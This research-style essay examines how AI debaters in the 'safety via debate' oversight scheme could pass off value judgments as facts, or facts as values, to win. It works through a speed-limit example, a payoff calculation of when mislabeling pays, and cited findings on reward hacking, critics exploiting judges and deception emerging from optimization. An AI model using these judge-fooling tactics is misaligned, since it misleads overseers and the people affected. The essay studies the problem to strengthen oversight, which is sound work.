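# How AI debaters can pass off values as facts, and facts as values

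## What does it mean to pass off a value as a fact, or a fact as a value?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check their work. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge picks one winner, and training rewards that debater. Many questions people would like to ask such systems, such as those about public policy or medical ethics, depend partly on facts and partly on values. A debater can gain an advantage on these questions by presenting a value choice as something the evidence has settled, or by dismissing an inconvenient finding as a matter of taste. Both moves are forms of relabeling, which means putting a premise in the wrong category because doing so helps one's side.

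### The debate method

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the rules of a zero-sum game between two debaters. Both see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

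"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have known any of this beforehand, and doesn't have to read a full list of the merits of both places, because each debater has a reason to raise whatever most hurts the other's case.

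The method rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar must keep a false story consistent with everything the opponent might bring up, while the opponent only has to find one inconsistency. The researchers supported this hope with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem takes. Suppose a fast procedure H replaces the human judge and returns true or false. If one system proposes an answer x to a question q and H checks it, the arrangement can solve problems whose solutions are easy to verify (the class NP). If a second system can reply with an objection y, the first needs an x that survives every objection, meaning that H(q, x, y) is true for all y. Longer debates add more layers of this kind. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect players can settle any problem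 in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and also includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go.

Irving and colleagues also ran one small experiment, using images of handwritten digits whose correct labels they knew. Their judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest and a dishonest debater each declared a digit, then took turns revealing pixels. The honest debater won 88.9% of these games, but only 74.4% when the dishonest debater did not have to commit to one false answer.

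### Why policy and ethical questions strain it

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a short public account with the same title as the paper, explains that when the full reasoning is too large to show a person, the debaters are supposed to narrow their disagreement to simpler and simpler factual disputes until they reach one that the judge can decide directly. A disagreement about values need not narrow in this way. Two debaters may agree on every measurable consequence of a policy and still disagree about whether it is worth having, with no simpler fact left to check. The vacation example makes this hard to see because the judge is also the traveller, so it is up to her how much warmth matters. Someone judging a debate about a city's traffic or a hospital's waiting list is weighing burdens that will fall on other people.

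Irving and colleagues saw part of the problem. They granted that someone could trust debate to tell cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, and they asked for experiments on value judgments with biased human judges. They also noted that focusing on a single consideration works well when the considerations combine by a simple operation, such as addition, but may not work otherwise. Lives and hours, for example, can't be added until someone decides how many hours a life is worth.

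Values also make debates harder to score. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed testing debate with human debaters in place of machines. Their first requirement was that the experimenters know the true answer, because otherwise nobody can measure whether a debate came out right. Carro and colleagues (2025) ran debates on subjective questions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, so they could not compute the judge's accuracy. Policy questions usually fall between the factual and the subjective. The factual part may have an answer key, but the value part does not, so even when a judge is right about every checkable premise, the verdict on the whole question cannot be scored.

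The difficulty also arises with questions that don't look moral. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science as its motivating case, and treats even that output as something people cannot assess without some judgment.

### Factual claims, value claims and the premise between them

A factual claim is one that evidence could in principle confirm or refute, even if it is false. For example, "The moon is 500 kilometres away" is a false factual claim. A debater who answers a false statistic by calling it "just an opinion" adds another mistake, because the statistic is still a factual claim.

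A factual claim also remains factual when people disagree heatedly about it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, with human judges who held either mainstream or skeptical beliefs about the disease. Despite the judges' initial disagreement, the claims had known answers, so the researchers could count how often the judges got them right.

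A value claim concerns what is good, fair or worthwhile, and people who agree on all the evidence can still disagree about it. Irving and Askell expected some disagreement about which actions are good to remain even if people had unlimited time to think and all the world's knowledge, and their biases were corrected. A claim about what people prefer, however, is factual. A survey could test whether most residents would accept a delay, for example, but not whether they are right to accept it, which is a value claim.

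Many sentences are mixed claims, which contain both a factual claim and a value claim. "The risk is unacceptable" asserts that a risk of some size exists and that people should not have to bear it. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova uses the term more narrowly, for a causal or statistical hypothesis in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgment. One of her examples is the finding that long commutes are associated with lower well-being, which depends on a view of what well-being is. The broader sense is more useful for debates, because much of what debaters say is recommendation or complaint rather than scientific hypothesis.

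The last term, bridge premise, means the value claim, often unstated, that connects an argument's facts to its conclusion about what someone should do. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how. The bridge premise is the missing step. Without it, the conclusion may still be sensible, but it does not follow from the facts alone.

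### A speed limit as the running example

Suppose a city is deciding whether to cut the speed limit on residential streets from 50 to 30 km/h. The lower limit would prevent 4 deaths a year and cost road users 400,000 hours of extra travel time a year. These numbers are invented, and so is the simplifying assumption that nothing else matters. Dividing one by the other gives 100,000 hours of delay for each death prevented. The argument for the change then has three premises:

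1. The lower limit would prevent 4 deaths a year. (factual)
2. It would cost 400,000 hours a year. (factual)
3. Preventing one death is worth more than 100,000 hours of delay. (value; the bridge premise)

Anyone who accepts all three should favour 30. Someone who accepts the first two but rejects the third should favour 50, and may do so without having misread any study. Irving and Askell suggested that when an AI system finds that a question depends on disagreement between people, it could fall back on inaction or on further human deliberation. The city can deliberate further. Inaction is less neutral than it looks, because a city that keeps the limit at 50 acts as though preventing a death is worth less than 100,000 hours.

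Suppose a debater arguing for 30 says, "The evidence shows that 30 is the right limit." The evidence in the example shows only the 4 deaths and the 400,000 hours. It doesn't show how many hours a life is worth, so a judge who accepts the sentence accepts a rate of exchange without having considered it. The debater has passed off a value as a fact. The debater might also argue that a person who dies with 40 years left to live loses about 350,000 hours, well over the 100,000 hours of delay per death, so simple arithmetic settles the question. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that an hour in slow traffic weighs as much as an hour of life lost. Many people would reject that assumption, some because they think the hour in traffic weighs more and others because they think it weighs less. If the delay amounts to twenty seconds a day for each of 200,000 drivers, some would say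 that it hardly counts, however large the total.

The opposing debater can relabel too, by passing off a fact as a value. "Whether slower traffic saves lives depends on how you feel about cars" treats the first premise as a matter of attitude, and invites the judge to ignore an effect that people can and do measure. Transport Scotland's *Emerging effects around the world* reports that Spain introduced a 30 km/h limit on single-lane urban roads in May 2021, and that 97 fewer people died on urban roads that year than in 2019, a drop of about 25%. This is weak evidence of what the limit achieved, because the new rule covered only part of 2021 and the pandemic had changed traffic in the meantime. Eurocities (2026) found that 75% of the 38 cities in its survey reported fewer deaths and injuries after lowering speeds, but the cities were reporting on their own policies. A more careful source is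 the meta-analysis by Ambros, Šípek and colleagues (2026), *Exploring the heterogeneity in impacts of 30 km/h speed interventions*, which pooled international studies and concluded that earlier reviews may have overestimated some effects. An honest opponent of the lower limit could use all of these points to dispute the size of the effect, but none of them makes the effect depend on how anyone feels about cars.

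The same goes for the delay. RMIT University's *30kph residential speed limit improves safety with little effect on travel times* reports a modelling study of Melbourne that found cutting the limit from 50 to 30 km/h on residential streets would not greatly affect car trip times. In a real debate, then, the supporter of the 30 km/h limit could attack the second premise with evidence and would not need to disguise the third.

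### Relabeling, lying, confusion and advocacy

A debater who claims that the lower limit would prevent 40 deaths a year, knowing that the figure is 4, is lying about a fact. Debate was designed to catch this kind of lie, because the opponent can produce the right figure. But a debater can pass off a value as a fact, or a fact as a value, while every figure in the transcript is correct. If the debater says anything false, it is about what kind of support a claim has, so an opponent who checks only the numbers will find nothing to refute. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises a closely related worry, citing evidence that language models can manipulate beliefs through how they use evidence, without making any directly false claim. An overseer might verify the right proposition and still accept an interpretation that the debater chose for strategic reasons.

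The claim "the evidence shows that 30 is the right limit" is false, since the evidence shows no such thing, and an alert opponent can point this out like any other error. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to punish misleading statements once the other side had exposed them. But *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) adds that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognizes it as one. A premise in the wrong category is probably harder to recognize than a wrong number, though this needs to be tested experimentally.

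Honest confusion can produce the same sentences. Alexandrova describes economists who treat people's willingness to pay as the definition of well-being, and so as needing no defence; a UK Treasury economist told a civil servant she knows that cost-benefit analysis "is what evaluation means!" She calls this danger inattention and considers it a misuse of the authority of science, even though the speaker may not have noticed any value judgment. Open advocacy is different from both. A debater who says "a death prevented is worth more than 100,000 hours of delay, and therefore the city should choose 30" is arguing for one side as hard as anyone, but the judge can see the bridge premise and reject it.

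Relabeling is strategic when the debater chooses the label to suit its side. For example, a debater might say when arguing for 30 that the evidence settles the matter, and when arguing for 50 that residents can't learn from any study how much delay a life is worth. The premise is the same in both debates, and only the assigned side has changed. A side-swap test, in which one debater argues both sides, is meant to detect this pattern. Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, found a similar, though presumably mostly unintentional, pattern among people. As their views grow more polarized, American partisans increasingly see their own side as holding facts and the other side as holding opinions.

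An AI debater doesn't need conscious intent either. Irving and Askell distinguished misleading behaviour from intentional deception because a system that learns from human data might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best. If judges more often pick debaters that present their values as findings, training will strengthen the habit, whether or not anything in the system represents it as a trick.

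### The warning that facts and values do not separate cleanly

All of these definitions assume that someone can separate an argument's factual premises from its value premises. Irving and Askell warned that this cannot be done cleanly when machines learn from human answers. Their first reason is that values refer to things in the world, so applying a value takes factual skill. To apply a rule that mentions gender, for example, a model must be able to recognize gender. They cited a study in which commercial classifiers with an error rate of 1% on white men failed on black women up to 34% of the time. A system with an acceptable rule may therefore apply it unfairly because of a factual error.

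Their second reason concerns the training data. Researchers usually ask people which of two statements or actions is better, and "better" can mean several things. Irving and Askell gave the examples "rain falls from clouds", "rain is good for plants" and "many people dislike rain". A person might prefer any of these to some alternative, and the answer would record the preference but not the reason for it.

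Alexandrova reaches a similar conclusion starting from science. One could try to make a mixed claim purely factual by stating it as a conditional, such as "if preventing a death is worth more than 100,000 hours, then 30 is the better limit." She traces this strategy to the philosopher Ernest Nagel and objects that value choices still have to be made at every later step, including the details of measurement. In the speed-limit case, somebody had to decide whether a bus passenger's delay counts the same as a driver's before anyone could calculate the 400,000 hours. She also argues that facts can support a value judgment without entailing it. For example, knowledge of what institutions do to orphans leads psychologists to regard attachment as part of a child's well-being. So a debater who offers evidence for a bridge premise isn't relabeling, as long as the premise is still clearly presented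 as a value claim.

The categories are still useful despite this. In the speed-limit example, a reader can fairly easily tell the third premise from the first two, though some borderline claims will be hard to classify under any scheme. The warning applies more strongly to the training signal, because a judge's verdict is just a choice between two debaters. The verdict looks the same whether the winner had better evidence about road deaths, held values closer to the judge's, or persuaded the judge that those values were part of the evidence.

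## What does a debater gain by mislabeling a premise?

A false label can help a debater because judges have reason to treat facts and values differently. The judge is supposed to rely on the debaters for facts, since they know more than she does, but she has her own priorities and no obvious reason to give them up. A debater whose value premise clashes with those priorities would do better if she mistook it for a factual finding. If a debater's factual premise is weak, it would help if she mistook it for a matter of priorities, which doesn't require empirical evidence.

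### A rule that demands evidence only for facts

The rules of a debate can widen this difference. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes a protocol in which two language models argue for opposite answers to a two-choice question. Training rewards them according to the judge's confidence. If the judge is 75% confident in answer A, its defender gets a small positive reward and the other debater a small negative one. To stop the debaters from making things up, Bowman wants them to back any "contingent factual claim" (one that could have turned out otherwise) with evidence, such as a link to a scientific paper or code that the judge can run. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about similar experiments, describes debates over short stories that the judge has not read. The debaters can use certified quotes from the text. A debater can use a quote to show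 that a character left her family, but not that she was wrong to leave.

Neither rule is a mistake in its own setting. Bowman wants judges to stay near 50-50 unless one side has given fully satisfactory evidence. His stated aim is to get reliable answers to factual questions that no human could otherwise answer, and he does not discuss relabeling. The rule causes a problem if someone applies it to policy questions. No paper could prove that preventing a death is worth more than 100,000 hours of delay, so a judge who demanded evidence for every premise would never decide the speed-limit debate. To reach a verdict, she has to exempt value claims, which gives debaters a reason to present factual premises as value claims.

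Suppose the debater arguing for 50 km/h wants to deny that the lower limit would prevent 4 deaths a year but has no study to cite. The rule requires the debater to find one or drop the point, but the debater can evade it by saying, "How seriously to take these safety projections is for each community to decide." This sounds like a value claim, so it can pass without a link. A judge who accepts it may then discount the projected deaths, although nobody has given her a reason to doubt the projection.

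The rule can also help the debater arguing for 30, who may cite a sound source for every number but never state the bridge premise, the only premise without a link.

Instructing judges to consider only facts would probably not solve this. Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate at OpenAI, argued on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP that debates tend to drift towards ethics because each side is trying to get the judge to choose one action over another. She recalled an American student debate in which one team argued, roughly, that its answer would make debating more fun and so benefit students. She also doubted that anyone should want to exclude such appeals altogether, since debate would then be useless for questions about what to do.

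Experimenters sometimes add pressure through their instructions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the researchers assigned each debater a statement to defend for three rounds. They told the debaters to use persuasive rhetoric as well as logic, reminded them that winning was the primary objective, and forbade them to concede. Such a debater can't withdraw a weak premise. Irving and colleagues had hoped to avoid the problem by letting debaters choose their own answers, even if both chose the same one, so that neither debater had to defend a falsehood.

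### When relabeling pays

A simple calculation shows when a false label is worth the risk. It is an illustration, not a result from any experiment. Take one premise, and let

- *a* be the debater's chance of prevailing on it if the false label goes unnoticed,
- *b* the chance under the honest label,
- *c* the chance if the judge catches the false label, and
- *d* the chance that she catches it.

With the honest label, the debater prevails with chance *b*. With the false one, the chance is (1 − *d*)*a* + *dc*, which equals *a* − *d*(*a* − *c*). Relabeling pays when this is greater than *b*. If *a* is greater than *c*, that happens when

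*d* < (*a* − *b*) / (*a* − *c*).

The numerator is what the debater gains if the mislabeling works, and the denominator is how much worse off the debater is if the judge catches it than if the judge misses it. The invented numbers below cover both values passed off as facts and facts passed off as values.

| Direction | *a* | *b* | *c* | Relabeling pays if *d* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-as-fact | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.57 |
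| Fact-as-value | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.75 |

In the value-as-fact row, the debater arguing for 30 has a 40% chance of winning if it openly asks the judge to accept the rate of 100,000 hours per death. If it says that the evidence settles the matter and she doesn't notice, its chance rises to 80%. Relabeling improves the debater's overall chance as long as the judge catches it less than about 57% of the time (0.4/0.7). If she catches it half the time, the debater wins in 45% of cases instead of 40%.

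In the fact-as-value row, the debater arguing for 50 has poor evidence against the 4 deaths and would win an honest dispute about them only 20% of the time. Persuading the judge that the figure is a matter of attitude raises its chance to 50%. The possible gain is smaller than in the first case, but the debater has little to lose, because honesty gives it only 0.1 more than getting caught. The threshold is therefore higher, at 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If a judge caught 60% of false labels, a debater would still gain by passing off a fact as a value, but not by passing off a value as a fact.

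As *b* approaches *c*, the threshold approaches 1, so a debater who is going to lose anyway should relabel unless discovery is nearly certain. Irving and colleagues described the same temptation more generally. A Go player who is behind may start a large, risky fight because the margin of defeat doesn't matter. They expected a losing debater to behave similarly, which might mean searching for a subtle but sound argument or misleading the judge.

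Even if a debater always lost the premise when the judge caught the false label (*c* = 0), the thresholds would fall only to 0.5 and 0.6. To deter mislabeling more strongly, the rules of the debate would have to impose a penalty beyond losing the premise.

The calculation assumes that this one premise decides the debate, that the debater cares only about winning, and that getting caught does no further damage to the debater's chances. In a real debate, a judge who catches one false label may stop trusting the debater on everything else. Suppose the premise counts for half of the outcome, and getting caught takes a further 0.2 off the debater's overall chance of winning. The value-as-fact threshold falls from 0.57 to about 0.36. The formula also treats *d* as fixed, although it depends on the opponent's skill and on how much attention the judge pays to labels. If debaters are rewarded for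 the judge's confidence, as Bowman proposes, the condition stays the same, but *a*, *b* and *c* stand for average confidence instead of chances of winning.

### How training could select for the habit

Training can teach a debater to mislabel premises even if the debater never calculates the gain. In a crude training method, developers might have a model argue many debates, keep the transcripts of those it wins, and train it to imitate them. In 1,000 debates, the model argues for 30. It happens to say that the evidence settles the question in 100 of them, and it states its bridge premise openly in the other 900. If the value-as-fact numbers apply and judges catch the false label 30% of the time, the mislabeled arguments win 59% of their debates and the open ones win 40%. The developers therefore keep 59 transcripts with mislabeled arguments and 360 with open ones, which raises the mislabeled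 share from 10% to 14%. If the win rates stay the same, that share passes half after six rounds.

Methods used in practice are more complicated, but reinforcement learning on verdicts still makes behaviour that led to favourable verdicts more common. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a comparable effect when they optimized language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. The simulated audiences were not judging debates, and the study measured deception rather than mislabeled premises, so it supports the mechanism but gives little indication of how strong the effect would be in debate.

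In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging whether each answer was right. When the model had no opponent, its reward kept rising while its accuracy declined, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The researchers could detect this reward hacking because they had the correct answers. They name "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks for which no such answers exist. Developers who trained debaters on policy questions would also see rising rewards, but could not use an answer key to tell whether the debaters were arguing better or mislabeling more premises.

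Instructions to label premises honestly might not hold up under this pressure. Kenton and colleagues also prompted their models towards misaligned behaviour and found that training could override the prompt and raise accuracy. The reward there favoured correct answers. If judges' verdicts instead favoured false labels, training could override an instruction to be honest. Mislabeling might also vary with the audience if debaters adapt to a judge's persona, a possibility that *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* examined.

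### Whether the opponent would expose it

In a zero-sum debate, the opponent has a reason to point out a false label. Experiments support the general idea that such an opponent helps the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges became more accurate when models were trained through self-play to win debates. Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics experiment, trained from the same model as the solver and rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge then remained able to tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without the critic, but its accuracy also held up as training continued.

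This reply works well when the debaters disagree about the mislabeled premise. If the supporter of 30 says that the evidence settles the question, the opponent can answer, "Those studies count deaths and hours. None of them shows that a death is worth 100,000 hours, and I don't think the city should give up that many hours to prevent one." The opponent loses nothing by objecting, because the objection leads straight to the point the opponent most wants to argue. Irving and colleagues also wanted judges to treat one exposed flaw as enough for a debater to lose, even when the debater's other arguments survived. Under these conditions *d* could easily exceed 0.57.

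The reply fails when both debaters rely on the same hidden value. Suppose they both assume that the right limit is the one with the best total of everyone's hours and lives. The supporter says the delay comes to 400,000 hours, the opponent says 900,000, and they spend the whole debate on traffic models. A judge who thinks children's safety on their own street should come before drivers' convenience, whatever the totals, never learns that both debaters have set her view aside. Irving and colleagues noticed a version of this problem, which is that a debate follows a single line of argument and so may involve premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not.

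A listener raised a similar worry after Bowman's talk, asking what happens if both AIs are confidently wrong about something important and neither can find the counterargument. Bowman answered that the judge must check the sources and the logic herself, and that a successful case would often be close to a proof. This helps with factual errors the debaters share, but a value they share has no source to check. A judge who insisted on something like a proof might still notice a missing step. Using one model for both debaters probably makes the problem worse, because two copies are likely to take the same values for granted. Irving and colleagues recommended using one model as an easy way to keep the two sides equally strong, and Kenton and colleagues trained a single model to play both roles.

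An opponent may also notice the false label but keep quiet because exposing it would reveal a hidden premise of its own. For example, the supporter of 30 may say the evidence favours 30, while the supporter of 50 says the evidence shows that 30 wastes time. Each relies on an unstated judgment about how many hours are worth one death. If either objects that no study can supply that number, both arguments lose their apparent scientific backing.

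The game is zero-sum, so if the debaters can predict the judge and full disclosure would hurt one of them, it would help the other, who then has a reason to object. But if they don't know whether she cares more about deaths or delays, both may expect even odds whether the premises are hidden or disclosed. Neither then has a reason to use limited words on the objection. Disclosure still matters a great deal to the judge, because it might reverse her verdict even though it leaves each debater's expected chance of winning unchanged.

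Finally, an objection is useless if the judge can't follow it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by Irving and Askell, describes an informal debate between human experts on a technical question in computer science. The lay judge misunderstood the question and so chose the lying debater. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the misunderstanding. Irving and Askell fixed the problem in a second debate by letting a judge ask questions throughout. An objection about labels could fail in a similar way. People ordinarily say things like "the evidence shows that 30 is right", so a judge might take the objection for a quibble about words.

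*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI adviser argues a side unopposed. On tasks in code, logic and mathematics, debate did better only when the judge model was above a certain level of capability. This doesn't show how capable a judge must be to follow a dispute about labels, but it is a reason not to assume that hearing an objection is enough.

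Ambiguous words make these objections even harder to follow. Barnes told Filan about a physics debate in which one debater used "the iceberg" to mean sometimes the ice alone and sometimes the ice and an air bubble inside it. The debater could choose a weak meaning when defending a claim and a strong one when drawing a conclusion from it. Claims that mix facts and values allow the same switch. "50 is not a safe speed" may mean that people die in crashes at that speed, or that the city should not tolerate those deaths. The debater can produce crash statistics when the opponent asks for evidence, and reply that it was only citing statistics when the opponent objects to the value judgment. A judge has to remember both answers to notice the switch.

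Judges might improve with practice. When another listener suggested that debaters would learn to exploit blind spots in human judgment, Bowman agreed that the worry was real, but he expected careful judges to stop falling for a fallacy once it had been pointed out enough times. His protocol tells judges whether they reached the right answer. To give them similar feedback on labels, someone would first have to decide which labels were correct, and that would be difficult for borderline claims that mix fact and value.

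The debaters' skills may also fluctuate. Irving and colleagues warned of a training cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to point out lies because there are none to practise on, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. If false labels became rare, opponents might likewise get worse at objecting to them, until *d* fell below the threshold and relabeling became advantageous again.

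### The gain from accusing falsely

An opponent who can win by exposing a false label can also win by claiming that a correct label is false. Suppose the supporter of 30 honestly presents the 4 deaths a year as a factual claim and cites a sound study. The opponent replies, "That figure reflects my opponent's priorities, not a finding." This accusation relabels a fact as a value, so the numbers from the table apply. The opponent has a 20% chance of winning if it disputes the study honestly, 50% if it makes the accusation and the judge believes it, and 10% if she sees through it. The accusation improves the opponent's chances unless she sees through it at least three times in four.

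A false accusation can also hurt a debater who states its values openly. If the supporter of 30 says that a death prevented is worth more than 100,000 hours, the opponent can call this an empirical claim and object that the supporter has cited no study. Under a rule that demands evidence for facts, the supporter then appears to have broken the rule by stating its values. Suppose this lowers the chance of winning under the honest label from 0.4 to 0.3. The threshold for value-as-fact then rises from 0.57 to about 0.71, which makes actual relabeling more attractive.

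Experiments with critics suggest that this danger arises in practice. Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic more whenever the judge rejected a solution, even if it was correct. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and attack only important flaws, but the reward was the same. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's replies grew much longer, and it won on almost all problems because the judge favoured long answers. Limiting critiques to 150 words kept the game balanced. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss, the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Both experiments used mathematics problems, where the judge could in principle check the disputed step. A word limit would probably do less against false accusations of mislabeling, which take one sentence to make and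 often several to answer.

Barnes illustrated the judge's difficulty to Filan with two physicists who each claim the other has made a mistake. A listener who knows no physics can't tell which claim to look into. Barnes suggested letting the debaters choose, with a small penalty for whoever chooses, because an honest debater who pursues a real mistake will eventually reach something plainly wrong and make up for the penalty. A dispute about a label may never reach such a point, particularly if the premise really does mix fact and value.

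Frequent false accusations would also weaken the true ones. Suppose 30% of premises are mislabeled, and opponents object to 90% of those but also to half of the correctly labeled ones. For every 100 premises, the judge would hear 27 justified objections and 35 unjustified ones, so only 44% of objections would be right. If she couldn't tell them apart, she would make fewer mistakes by ignoring every objection than by accepting every one. A debater who mislabeled a premise would then be caught only if the judge noticed it herself.

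## What does research on science advice say about advocacy presented as science?

Human experts passed off values as facts long before anyone proposed debates between AI systems. Scientists who advise a government know more about their subject than the officials they advise, and some also want a particular policy to win. Political scientists and lawyers have written a good deal about what happens when such advisers present their policy preferences as scientific findings. Most of this work is case studies and arguments, but a few experiments have measured how much scientists lose by being open about their preferences.

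### Pielke's four roles

The best-known framework comes from *The Honest Broker*, a book by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. In its closing chapter, *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke (2007) argues that scientists can choose whether and how to take part in politics, and that the choice affects science as well as policy. He describes four roles, which can be illustrated with the speed-limit example. A pure scientist studies how impact speed affects injuries, publishes the results and has no further contact with the city. A science arbiter answers the council's factual questions, such as how many deaths a lower limit would prevent. An issue advocate tries to narrow the council's choice, often to a single option, and so argues for 30 km/h.

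The honest broker clarifies the options or adds to them. For the city, that could mean setting out the likely deaths and delays under limits of 30, 40 and 50, and under a limit of 30 near schools only, then leaving the decision to the council. In a later newsletter series, also titled *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke compares this role to a travel website, which shows people their options without telling them which to choose.

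Which role fits depends on how much people disagree about values and how uncertain the facts are. Pielke explains this with a thought experiment, which American Scientist (2008) recounts in a review of the book. A reader is in an auditorium with 50 other people when someone shouts that a tornado is coming. Everyone wants to survive, so information about when the tornado will arrive and how strong it will be more or less settles whether to go down to the basement. The same group then has to decide whether to permit abortion in its community. Information about fetal development may be relevant, but no amount of it will make the two sides agree. Pielke calls the first situation "tornado politics" and the second "abortion politics".

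A science arbiter is useful in tornado politics because the group needs little more than good answers to factual questions. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* (Dotson, 2022) summarizes Pielke's advice that when values are in dispute and uncertainty is high, the remaining choice is between issue advocacy and honest brokering. Even then, Pielke doesn't think an honest broker is always necessary, because advocates may together already cover the whole range of options.

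Even tornado politics has a bridge premise, that the people in the auditorium ought to stay alive, but nobody has to state it because nobody rejects it. The speed limit falls somewhere between tornado politics and abortion politics, since almost everyone wants fewer deaths but people disagree about how much delay to accept. A debater passes off a value as a fact by treating the whole question as tornado politics, and a fact as a value by treating even the 4 deaths as abortion politics.

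### Stealth issue advocacy

Pielke criticizes a fifth kind of adviser, the stealth issue advocate. *Stealth Issue Advocacy* (Pielke, 2010) applies the term to scientists who claim to be focusing on science but are really trying to advance a political agenda, which their scientific authority then hides. Pielke does not object to scientists who argue openly for a policy, and he calls advocacy a noble role in a democracy.

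One of Pielke's examples is the reaction to *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, a 2001 book in which the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg disputed pessimistic accounts of the environment. *Scientific American* published a series of attacks on Lomborg under the heading "Science Defends Itself from *The Skeptical Environmentalist*", as Jonathan Adler recounts in *Devaluing Science*, another review of Pielke's book, published in The New Atlantis. Pielke thought an accurate heading would have described one political perspective defending itself against another, but that heading would have carried much less authority.

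Lomborg's book raised at least two questions. One was whether his numbers were right, which other scientists were well placed to check. The other was what societies should spend their money on, given the right numbers. A scientist who corrects a statistic is treating a factual question as factual. But the heading presented the whole dispute as science against its enemies, so a reader could take errors in the statistics as a refutation of Lomborg's priorities. Adler adds that Lomborg encouraged the same confusion by presenting his own examination as value-neutral.

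Pielke's 2010 example is less convincing. Jane Lubchenco, then head of the US agency responsible for weather and climate data, had told reporters that climate change was already happening and that there was a "well-orchestrated" effort to confuse people about it. She said her agency's role was to inform people, not to convince them. Pielke replied that she obviously did want to convince people, and accused her of waging a political battle through science. He may have been right about her aims, but the remarks he quoted do not recommend any policy, and wanting the public to believe a factual claim is not in itself a political agenda. To support his charge, he would have had to name the policy she was promoting and the value premise she was hiding.

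### Loaded words

The fisheries scientist Robert Lackey uses the term "normative science" for information developed, presented or interpreted with an unstated preference for some policy. He gives the example of whether to remove dams to restore salmon runs in the Pacific Northwest. Scientists can estimate with some confidence how removing a particular dam would affect the salmon, but that estimate doesn't determine whether salmon should take priority over flood protection, irrigation or electricity. Lackey wants scientists to leave that decision to policymakers.

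Lackey is also concerned about terms such as "degradation", "improvement" and "ecosystem health", which imply that one state of a river is the right one. A scientist who uses them may have recommended a policy without noticing, and Lackey calls this stealth advocacy even when it is unintentional. A reader of his essay objected that a huge clearcut above a salmon stream would in fact degrade the habitat for salmon, and that saying so leaves open whether society should allow the clearcut. Another reader answered that "degrade" also has a moral meaning, which may be harmless among freshwater biologists but not in a public debate.

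The first reader's sentence is acceptable because it specifies a standard. It says the stream becomes worse *for salmon*, so anyone can ask whether salmon are what matters. "The dam degrades the river" specifies no standard, so it contains a hidden value claim. A ban on evaluative words would therefore forbid some honest sentences and still let a debater recommend a policy in neutral words.

Lackey (2008), in *Scientists and Democracy*, also repeats a comparison from Pielke's book that works like an informal side-swap test. Many scientists were appalled when politicians let their preferences influence the intelligence on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. Yet Lackey writes that many of them see nothing wrong with arguing for their own preferences on stem cells or climate change, where the facts are also only part of the decision.

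### Wagner's science charade

Pielke and Lackey mostly discuss individual scientists, but Wagner (1995) studied institutions. In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, she argued that US agencies exaggerate how much science contributes to their limits on toxic substances so that they can avoid responsibility for the policy choices involved.

Her account of how an agency sets a limit shows where those choices are hidden. Suppose the agency wants a concentration of formaldehyde in drinking water that would harm no more than one person in a million. That goal is an openly stated policy choice. To find the concentration, the agency usually starts from experiments in which animals received very high doses. Someone must then decide whether to count benign tumours as well as malignant ones, which curve to use to estimate the effects of low doses from those of high ones, and how much more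 sensitive people are than the animals. Regulators often assume that people are 100 times more sensitive.

Experiments can't settle these matters at a reasonable cost. Showing with 95% confidence that a low dose causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million would require about six million rodents, kept for up to two years. Yet risk estimates for the same exposure to saccharin ranged from one death per billion people to 1,200 cancer cases per million, depending on the assumed dose-response curve.

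Wagner uses the physicist Alvin Weinberg's word "trans-scientific" for questions like these, which are factual but which science cannot answer. How cautious to be in the meantime is a question of value. When an agency reports its limit as the result of a calculation, it presents a decision about caution as a finding about formaldehyde. Only someone who knows the limits of the experiments is likely to notice, which keeps the chance of getting caught (*d* in the earlier calculation) low.

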